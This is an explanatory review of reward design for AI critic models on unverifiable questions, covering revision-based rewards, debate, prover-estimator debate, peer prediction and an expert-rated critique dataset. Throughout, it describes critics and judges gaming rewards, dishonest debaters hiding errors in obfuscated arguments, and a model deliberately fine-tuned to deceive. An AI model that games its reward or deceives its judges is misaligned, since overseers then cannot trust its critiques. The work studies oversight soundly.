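# How to reward AI critics of arguments and research when no answer can be checked

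## What a critic is rewarded for, and what is missing when nothing can be checked

An AI critic is a language model that writes objections to a text, such as a computer program, a solution to a mathematics problem, a philosophical argument or a research plan. Its objections can help a human reader notice flaws or help a second model improve its own work. A critique is the set of objections a critic writes to one text, and a position text is the argument, proposal or essay that a critique attacks.

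*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of the first use. The researchers gave model-written critiques to human labellers who were looking for faults in answers. The labellers then reported more faults in about the same time, and they edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. Reports of minor faults rose most, but reports of major and critical faults rose too. However, the researchers counted the faults that labellers accepted, and the critic was trained on data from the same pool of labellers. A false objection that convinced them would also have raised the count.

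### Training by reward

Much of the later work trains critics by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The reward can come from a verifier, a procedure that settles whether an output is correct, such as a set of unit tests that a program must pass. It can also come from a judge, meaning a person or another model that scores the output by opinion. Either way, the reward is the only information about an output's quality that training uses.

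Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training method. The model writes several outputs for the same task, and each output's advantage is A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one critique in four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.73 and the rest about −0.58. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

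### Where it works: code and mathematics

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to code with a method called CTRL. A generator model writes a program for a competition problem. The critic reads the problem and the program, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The generator, which stays fixed while the critic trains, revises its program using the critique. A sandbox runs the revised program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

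Xie and colleagues regard the quality of a critique as hard to measure directly, so they use the revision test, which scores a critique by whether the text revised in response to it does better on a verifier. In their case, the text is a program.

Before this stage, they had a model with access to the test results write critiques, then trained the critic on those critiques with the results removed.

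On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the generator (Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that was also the critic's starting point) solved 7.88% of problems at the first attempt. Revising its programs using the untrained model's critiques raised this to 8.36%, and using the trained critic's raised it to 11.76%. The untrained model's critiques also led to 11.76% when it could see the test results while writing them, so on this benchmark training made up for the missing results. Five rounds of critique and revision with the trained critic reached 16.24%. Revision turned a correct program into a wrong one on 0.85% of problems with the trained critic, against 1.82% with the untrained one.

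The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model that was not used in the critic's training, but less consistently. With the critic's comments, GPT-4o's score on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03%. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored higher with comments from the untrained critic (35.36%) than from the trained one (33.39%).

The revision test is an imperfect measure of a critique's quality, since a generator can repair its program after a vague critique or ignore a bad one. The CTRL results are weak evidence of this. The critic's F1 score for telling passing programs from failing ones, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 61.19 to 68.55 during the head start, when the critic learned from known test results. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.10.

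Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined the gap directly. Their tasks were mathematics problems, with the known answers as verifier, and they tried three ways of paying a critic through the revised answer:

- 1 if the revised answer is correct, 0 otherwise;
- the score of the revised answer minus the score of the original;
- 1 for a wrong answer put right, 0.2 for a right answer kept right, 0 otherwise.

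With the first two rewards, the critics became too conservative. They protected correct answers but repaired few wrong ones. It makes sense that these two rewards had similar effects, because a critique can't change the original answer's score, so subtracting that score doesn't change which critiques earn more. The third reward made the critics aggressive. They repaired more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones, probably because a repair was rewarded five times as much as a preserved answer, so a critic in doubt did better to recommend a change. Under all three rewards, the critics' suggestions became more helpful, but their verdicts stayed poor. They got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

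The repair trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer agrees with the answer key, and revisions don't affect the reward. The second stage rewards correct revisions, but it also adds 0.2 times the verdict reward and penalises the critic for drifting from the first-stage model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained this way gave correct verdicts 85.20% of the time, compared with 71.42% for one trained by the CTRL method. Accuracy after revision was 58.40% with this critic and 53.86% with the CTRL critic, compared with 45.74% with no critic. When Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage, a smaller critic's verdict accuracy on AQuA, a multiple-choice set, fell by about eight points, and the accuracy of the revised answers fell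 by about three.

So the problem has a remedy, but it requires the verifier to check both the original answer and the revision. Newer designs for code also rely on tests. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), the critic attaches a score between 0 and 1 to its critique. It trains on the output of a coder that is still learning, so it keeps seeing the mistakes the coder currently makes. The coder's reward depends on whether its code passes hidden unit tests.

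### Questions without an answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual, roughly, when nobody has a realistic way to reach the true answer or a widely accepted method for settling the question, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most of the clear examples come from ethics, free will and consciousness. Whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring numbers is not a conceptual question, however hard it is, and neither is whether a given chemical causes cancer. Many fields include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, for example, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical question, while what properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual one.

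Cooper and colleagues deal with the missing answers by judging arguments and leaving the conclusions open. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it breaks down when utilities are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice has not dealt with the point, but nearly irrelevant if she explicitly limited her claim to finite cases. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on both assessments. Cooper and colleagues admit that this approach is hard to justify theoretically, and they point instead to philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments because so few of the debates have ever ended. LMCA, their collection of expert-rated critiques, also depends on people being able to judge arguments without settling the conclusions.

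If arguments can be judged, it is tempting to keep the revision test and put a judge where the unit tests were. A small example shows what goes wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, discuss a training scheme that makes a compact research proposal, here with one safeguard added:

> We want a model that can design experiments to show whether another model is honest. Nobody can score such designs reliably, so we will train our model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, using only evaluations run after its training data ends. It must learn what drives honest and dishonest behaviour to predict these results well, and this should make it better at designing experiments.

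Suppose two critics review the proposal by Bowkis and colleagues. The first objects that the existing evaluations may not measure honesty, in which case the model only learns to predict scores on flawed tests. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it challenges a central assumption of their plan. The second critic objects that the model may have memorised published results. This is a common and often fair concern in machine learning, but it is wrong here because the proposal uses only evaluations that are newer than the training data.

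The next step in CTRL would be to run the revised proposal against its tests, but there are none. Even if someone carried out the whole project, they would still have to judge whether the experiments designed by the trained model reveal honesty, which nobody could reliably do at the start.

A judge can still score each revision, but the scores may be misleading. Suppose the author answers the first critique by adding the sentence "we will first confirm that the evaluations measure honesty", with no idea how to do it. The flaw remains, but the proposal reads as if it were gone. The author answers the second critique, which is mistaken, by adding a redundant paragraph on memorisation checks that makes the proposal seem more careful. Both revisions may score higher than the original. The mistaken critique may even earn a higher reward than the correct one, because it is much easier to satisfy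 on paper.

The right response to the memorisation objection was to leave the proposal alone. In code, the critic is still rewarded when the generator leaves a correct program alone, because the program passes, whereas a program broken by bad advice fails. But a judge who looks for improvement between two drafts will find none if the draft hasn't changed. There is also no revision to score if the first critique is right and the problem can't be fixed, because the author should then drop the plan. Unlike a competition problem, a research idea may have no correct solution.

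GRPO can turn a judge's small scoring errors into large advantages. Suppose four critiques lead to equally good revisions, but the judge gives one of them 0.71 for its smoother prose and the others 0.70. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.73 for the first critique and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if one program had passed its tests and three had failed. Unit tests would give four equally correct programs the same reward, so there would be no update.

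### Why anyone wants critics of alignment writing

Much of the interest in this problem comes from plans to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats evaluating that research as a central obstacle, partly because developers who have an evaluation signal can train directly on it. He separates work that improves a clear metric, work that experiments or formal methods can check, and conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. His examples of conceptual research are threat models, overall safety strategies, and critiques of alignment methods that nobody can yet test. He thinks humanity's record of evaluating such work looks weak.

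He is not pessimistic about it. He thinks analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a forceful objection, even where they disagree about the answers. He also suspects that the first systems able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts will not need major conceptual advances, and that automated experiments could then improve the evaluation of everything else. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* was more pessimistic, arguing that AI capabilities researchers can check their work against revenue or chip production, while alignment researchers have only "potentially faulty human judgement", and that this difference may remain however much effort goes into closing it.

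Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as experts, their output may dwarf what people produce unaided. It therefore matters a great deal whether models reach that point before or after they gain dangerous capabilities. Current training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and models lag where these are missing, as they are in much of the work on AI risk.

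Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe an error that a good critic would have to catch. In their example, ten papers each offer evidence that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. The risk looks low if the papers are read as independent evidence, but it is much higher if all ten share one unproven assumption about how such models behave. A reader who checks the papers one at a time may never notice this. Since such a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model, they conclude that AI agents must learn to make these judgements reliably the first time. They also argue that human feedback alone cannot teach this, because training on approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to spot.

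The research group Forethought shares the ambition and the worry. Its article *AI for AI for epistemics* singles out conceptual research as the most troubling case for automation, because people are bad at judging in the moment whether an idea clarifies something or is merely satisfying. A training process that rewards what people find helpful could easily end up rewarding persuasiveness. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Philosophers could then grade models somewhat better at philosophy than they are, those models could grade the next generation, and so on. The post grants that recognising good philosophy might stop being easier than producing it at some level. It also assumes that graders who mean to reward sound reasoning actually do so, which is what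 is in doubt for critics.

The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* doubts that the effort is wise, for two reasons. First, poor judgement on messy questions without clear answers also holds back AI research in general, so improving it would speed up the whole field and leave less time for safety. Second, trust may be scarcer than skill. The post argues that skill at conceptual work will probably arrive as models improve, but nobody yet knows how to prevent even ordinary faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

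A researcher who works on a decision-theory dataset replied in the comments that training on one kind of task typically does not spread very far, and that AI developers often say a philosophy dataset is too remote from their products to help much. Many parts of philosophy also seem separable from the skills that drive AI research. Both sides of the dual-use question are guessing about how training generalises, and neither has an experiment that settles it. More important for critics, the researcher conceded that without a reliable signal, a developer who samples a vast number of answers will probably fail to pick out the rare one with a useful new idea, and is more likely to train on noise or teach the model to exploit its graders.

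The sources that people have proposed for such a signal are these:

- ratings of individual critiques by experts;
- judge models trained to reproduce those ratings;
- rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often weighted, that a judge applies;
- records of human peer review;
- planted flaws, errors that someone inserts into a sound text so that their place is known;
- skill carried over from mathematics, code and other checkable domains;
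- contests between models, such as debate, in which two models argue before a judge.

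## Theory: when a reward makes honest criticism pay

With any of these signals, a wrong objection will sometimes score higher than a right one. The effect on the critic's learning depends on how often this happens and on the penalty for a rejected objection.

### A break-even model

The model in this passage is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A critic has one possible objection to a position text and can either raise it or stay silent. It earns 1 if the judge accepts the objection, loses c if the judge rejects it, and gets 0 for silence. The critic believes that the objection is valid with probability p. The judge accepts valid objections at rate t and invalid ones at rate f, so the chance of acceptance is

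a = pt + (1 − p)f.

Speaking earns a − (1 − a)c on average. This beats silence when a > c/(1 + c).

Suppose f = 0.3, so the judge accepts three in ten invalid objections. An objection that the critic knows to be false then has a = 0.3, and raising it increases the critic's expected reward unless the penalty c exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With no penalty, every objection increases the expected reward, so the critic does best by raising as many as it can invent.

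A penalty large enough to stop the bluffing can also deter correct objections. Some real flaws are hard to recognise, and the judge might accept correct objections to them only half the time (t = 0.5). With c = 1, the critic gains from objecting only if a exceeds 0.5, which is impossible here even when the critic is certain it is right.

The problem is worse when the false objection is more convincing than the correct one. If the judge accepts a familiar but mistaken objection 60% of the time, the critic gains on average by raising it whenever the penalty c is below 1.5, but gains by raising the correct but subtle objection only when c is below 1. Any penalty low enough to encourage the correct objection therefore also encourages the mistaken one, and a penalty between 1 and 1.5 encourages only the mistaken one.

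Repetition can also help a bluffing critic. If the judge accepts each false objection independently with probability f = 0.3, it accepts at least one of ten with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Repetition doesn't help if every rejection is penalized enough that a false objection loses reward on average. It does help when only the best attempt counts, as in best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

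### Debate as a zero-sum reward

One way to lower f is to let someone answer the objection before the judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models against each other. Both models state an answer to the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains exactly what the other loses.

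In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had been the only critic, a judge who had never heard of expedited passports would have accepted her objection.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope both models will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

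They also give a reason for hope from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can only do quick checks, whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question. If one model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, together they can solve the problems in the class NP. If two models debate for polynomially many turns and play perfectly, the judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class.

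For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a huge number x and how many of them are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If x has n binary digits, the debate takes about n rounds, although the full count covers up to 2ⁿ numbers.

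The proof assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. *AI safety via debate* reports a small experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six of them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues point out that debate needs evidence like these pixels, which a debater can reveal but can't fake. A dispute about a thought experiment has little such evidence, since the two sides may disagree about what the thought experiment shows.

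### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block these tactics.

In one of these changes, Barnes and Christiano adopted a proper scoring rule, under which a debater maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability it actually believes. Rewarding whichever debater's forecast turns out closer to the truth would encourage overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A proper scoring rule would also suit a critic that is unsure of its objection.

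They found no rule that dealt with what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error somewhere, and neither side knows where. In their simplest example, the debate is about whether RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography, has any prime factors. The honest debater knows it does, because a quick test shows the number is composite. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which would amount to factoring the number, which neither debater can do.

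Barnes and Christiano thought this trick would be easy to spot, but they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that has about an even chance of being true if the final answer is wrong. After many such steps, the dishonest debater has probably made enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up for comparison, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

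In the break-even model, suppose a critic knows that exactly one step of a 30-step argument is wrong but can't tell which. An objection to any particular step has p = 1/30. Even with a perfect judge (t = 1 and f = 0), the expected reward for raising it is positive only if c is below 1/29, or about 0.03. If c is higher, the critic expects to lose reward by objecting to any step, even though it is certain that the argument fails.

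Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited abilities, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short or robust enough to survive a few errors. They add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Much conceptual criticism is probably like this, since a reader can be fairly sure that a plan fails before knowing which assumption is wrong.

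### Prover-estimator debate

A possible reply is to make the debaters write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which requires this, the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing power is limited. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long to write, even when the model's own reasoning was short.

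Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short and change what the critic has to do:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into q subclaims.
2. The estimator, who plays the critic's part, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
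4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until it is small enough for a human to judge.

In each round, if the prover correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount. Before the last round, an error means that the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its earlier estimate for the claim they support. In the last round, it means a disagreement with the human.

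Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can find it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01, so the prover earns very little. The estimator only has to be suitably doubtful, without naming the flaw, which removes the difficulty that the critic faced with the 30-step argument.

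Under the main theorem, an honest prover receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, so a prover that mostly lies receives almost nothing.

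The honest prover's guarantee assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. By the same definition, a proof with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. With three levels of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the proof, and training would need correspondingly more debates to detect it.

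The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need stability. But if the only available argument for a true claim is fragile, the estimator can defeat that argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. A critic trained in this role would therefore learn to attack correct but fragile arguments as well as false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of error, because their protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the supporting argument is unstable. Barnes and Christiano had posed that very problem, so the new protocol mostly avoids it rather than solving it. Many philosophical arguments would fare badly under the protocol because they depend on every premise in a chain being true.

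The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability, but other gaps remain between the theorem and a usable reward. To show that a good estimator exists, the proof describes a procedure that would need the true answers to run, so we don't know whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The human verdict at the bottom also has to be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve. On a conceptual question, careful people may disagree about even the smallest subclaim.

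### Peer prediction

Peer prediction does without a judge of correctness. It pays a reporter according to how well the report predicts other people's reports. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, describe a simple version. A company wants two hospitals to label medical images as benign or malignant, and nobody knows the true diagnoses. Each hospital's payment is

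(share of matching labels on the same image) − (share of matching labels on different images).

If both hospitals label everything benign, their labels always match, even on different images, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. If they look carefully, and their labels match 80% of the time on the same image but only 50% of the time on different images, each earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Subtracting the match rate on different images removes the reward for agreeing by habit.

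The general form of this payment is mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of possible reports. It is zero when the reports are independent. It also has a property called the data-processing inequality, by which nobody can raise it by altering a report without new information about the item. A reporter who lies, guesses or leaves things out can therefore only lower the expected payment, provided that the other reporter is honest. There is one harmless exception. If both hospitals swap the two labels, they earn as much as for the truth, because the swap loses no information.

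Using this formula requires estimating the probabilities. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of this quantity exists for a finite sample, although one does for a related measure, determinant mutual information. Estimation is manageable for ratings and multiple-choice labels, but counting matches is useless for written reviews because two are almost never identical.

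### Peer prediction for written reviews

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, let a language model supply the probabilities. In their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), the model reads one review of a paper and the reviewer earns

log P(second review | first review).

If the first review points out a missing baseline, the language model assigns a higher probability to a second review with the same complaint, so the first review scores higher. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when the model's forecast matches the real distribution of second reviews, and an honest first review is the best basis for that forecast. If the model's forecasts are within ε of that distribution, a reviewer can gain at most ε by being lazy or dishonest, so the guarantee depends on how good the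 model is.

A shallow review can still get some reward by repeating the paper's topic. A second version, GSPPM (the S stands for synopsis), also gives the language model the abstract, so a review that only restates the abstract adds nothing to the forecast.

Lu and colleagues tested both versions on 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. They drew pairs of human reviews and replaced the first of each pair with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Before scoring, a language model rewrote all reviews in a standard style. With GPPM, the replacement lowered the score by an average of 10.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4. With GSPPM, the score fell by 9.2 for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 for GPT-4.

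Individual results varied widely around these averages. The GSPPM difference for GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 14.7. Assuming a normal distribution, which the differences roughly followed, the human review scored higher than the GPT-4 review only about 64% of the time. That may be enough for an incentive that works over many reviews, but it is a poor guide to any single critique. The test also assumed that the human reviews were better, without checking whether their objections were correct. Since the second review was also human, some of the advantage may come from people raising the same points as each other.

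Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the idea into a metric called GEM, which subtracts a baseline:

GEM = log P(second review | first review) − log P(second review).

GEM-S also shows the language model the abstract. Xu and colleagues checked these scores against an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when simply asked to score each review.

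The plain judge did worse when the researchers tampered with reviews of ICLR 2023 papers. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting every other sentence | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Substituting a review written from the abstract alone | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
| Rephrasing by GPT-4o | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
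| Adding meaningless sentences | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

The second row matters most for critics. GPT-4o gave higher scores to reviews by a model that had never seen the paper than to reviews by people who had read it. Such reviews sound right, and a critic trained on GPT-4o's scores would have little reason to read past the abstract. GEM-S lowered the scores of these reviews more than it did for any other change.

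GEM may also reward reviewers for repeating limitations that a paper already admits. When Xu and colleagues used GEM to rank language models as reviewers, several large models scored above the human average. The human reviewers came first only when the forecasting model also saw a summary of the strengths and weaknesses stated in each paper. Xu and colleagues suspect that the language models had earned points by repeating the stated limitations, which human reviewers tend not to do.

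Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train models. Their reward has the same form as GEM but scores answers to questions instead of reviews. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive, to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary judge models did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times the size of the model computing the scores.

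This is encouraging for training with a weak supervisor, but the researchers measured success by accuracy on questions with known answers. Independent honest answers to such questions tend to converge on the truth, but it is less clear what they converge on when nobody can settle the question.

### Shared errors and lone objections

Peer prediction rewards whatever reviewers have in common, which can include a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a batch of research proposals mention published results. Reviewers habitually object that the model may have memorised those results. The objection is always wrong, but each reviewer independently raises it on 80% of these proposals and never on the others.

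Suppose a reward like GEM's is based on whether a reviewer raises this objection, with probabilities that fit the usual reviewers. On a proposal that mentions published results, a reviewer who raises the objection gains about 0.33 on average. A better reviewer who sees that it doesn't apply and leaves it out loses about 0.81. Raising a real flaw that nobody else has noticed adds nothing to the better reviewer's reward, because it doesn't help predict anyone else's review.

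This case doesn't contradict the truthfulness theorems, because they don't cover it. Lu and colleagues, for instance, assume that all careful reviewers draw their impressions from the same distribution, but the better reviewer draws from a different one. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for differences in prior beliefs, but participants in a varied pool can still share a habit.

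Qiu and colleagues' partial answer is that someone with more information can in principle help to predict people with less. A student who solves a tricky problem, for example, can often guess where others will go wrong. The better reviewer could therefore earn money by writing that other reviewers will probably raise memorisation. However, this rewards forecasting other people's mistakes, which a critic can do well without finding any flaws in the text.

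Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, identifies the related problem that agreement between reports understates how much information each contains about the truth. If the truth is a fair coin flip and two reporters each independently get it wrong 10% of the time, each report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin flip but only 0.32 bits about the other report.

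Robertson replaces the peer with repeated runs of the same model. The procedure counts how many new runs it takes to match the model's first output on the same task, and how many it takes on other, randomly drawn tasks. The reward is high when a match comes quickly on the same task and slowly on the others. On average, it equals the information that the output carries about the task. This works without an answer key, although the number of runs is random and has no upper limit.

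For a critic, the task is the position text, so a high reward shows that its critiques are specific to that text. This would catch a critic that sends the same vague complaints to everyone, but it doesn't show that the critiques are correct. A critic would get the maximum reward if it made the same mistaken objection every time it read a given text and a different mistaken objection for each other text.

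### Is a critique easier to judge than the text?

Debate and judge-based rewards both rely on the assumption that an objection is easier to judge than the text it attacks. Irving and colleagues use a version of this assumption when they suggest training a model to imitate the human judge, reasoning that judging a debate takes less ability than debating.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people who find a text too hard to judge could instead judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions, 64 from each of five kinds of exam. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others saw two people's answers, with reasoning, and wrote a critique that ended in their own answer. A third group saw the answers and two of these critiques, then wrote a critique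 of the critiques that also ended in their own answer.

Accuracy rose at each level, from 66.29% to 82.50% to 90.62% on school mathematics and from 49.11% to 58.13% to 60.94% on English reading. The time per question stayed about the same or fell.

However, the later participants benefited from everyone else's work. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared each critique of critiques with a majority vote among simpler judgements that took the same total effort. Against a vote among ordinary critiques, the extra level gained 4.0 points in mathematics and between 0 and 2.6 points in the other four exams. With 64 questions, 4 points is fewer than three questions. So people judge well when they can read other people's critiques, but there is little evidence that the recursion itself adds much.

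The next experiment used questions on which the AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, did better than the participants. On hard mathematics questions, participants scored 43.75% alone and the model scored 63.28%. Participants who critiqued the model's answers reached 68.75%, and those who judged its critiques reached 70.31%. One level higher, accuracy fell to 65.62%. On an English test with the same model, the highest level did best, with accuracy of 67.19%, 64.06% and 71.88% at the three levels in turn. People can evidently improve on a stronger model's work by judging it, but adding a level doesn't reliably help.

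When models did the judging, they mostly failed to improve on their first answers. Qwen2.5-14B was right 98.4% of the time when both answers it was given were correct, 55.5% when only one was, and 1.1% when neither was. Higher levels did no better when both inputs were wrong. Because this model is old and small, we can infer little about current models from the exact figures. But the results show how a shared error can pass through several layers of criticism, much as it does in peer prediction.

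Wen and colleagues could tell that judging had become easier because all of these questions had an answer key. For conceptual questions, the closest thing to support is Cooper and colleagues' view that people can assess an argument without settling its conclusion. This view is plausible for some objections but doubtful for others.

The two critiques of the honesty proposal show that some objections are harder to judge than others. A judge can reject the objection about memorisation by finding the sentence that says the evaluations are newer than the training data. The judge can accept the objection that the evaluations may not measure honesty only after forming a view on what they do measure, which is most of the work of judging the proposal. In the break-even model, t may be close to 1 for a flaw that a judge can look up in the text and much lower for a flaw in a central assumption. If every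 rejected objection carried the same penalty, a critic would learn to report slips that are easy to look up and keep quiet about the assumptions on which the plan depends.

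## Rating studies: how far experts agree on the quality of a critique

Researchers can measure whether people who independently rate the same critique of a conceptual argument give it similar marks. This is weaker than measuring how often a judge accepts valid or invalid objections, which is impossible without an answer key.

Agreement between judges gives some information about their accuracy. If two judges are each right with probability q and err independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 70% would mean that each is right about 82% of the time. This estimate is optimistic. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, which analyses evaluators' scores of research papers, notes that evaluators can also agree because they share a prejudice or misread a paper in the same way.

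### The LMCA dataset

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) from position texts, critiques of them and expert ratings of the critiques. The position texts range from a single line to essays of many pages, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. A few come from transcripts of debating competitions and from law school admission tests. Some critiques are by people and others by language models, and each is meant to refute its position as fully as possible.

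The dataset has two versions. The first, from 2025, has 951 critiques of 442 position texts, with 1,458 ratings by six raters. The August 2026 version has 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts, with 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of these critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld rated the other 16. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so over half of the critiques must have just one rating.

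A rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Raters don't see each other's first ratings. When two ratings differ widely, the raters usually discuss the critique and may revise their ratings. The dataset includes the ratings from before and after the discussion.

### The seven ratings

Each rating runs from 0 to 1:

- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
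- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true;
- clarity: whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means;
- dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing to an argument;
- single issue: whether the critique keeps to one objection;
- overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, that either would establish Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. Refuting X alone lowers the probability of Z to 50%, a third of the way to zero, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. A strength of 0.5 means that the critique would halve the confidence of a reader who had found the attacked claims compelling. The rater estimates the effect on this imagined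 reader, whose view of the conclusion may differ from the rater's own.

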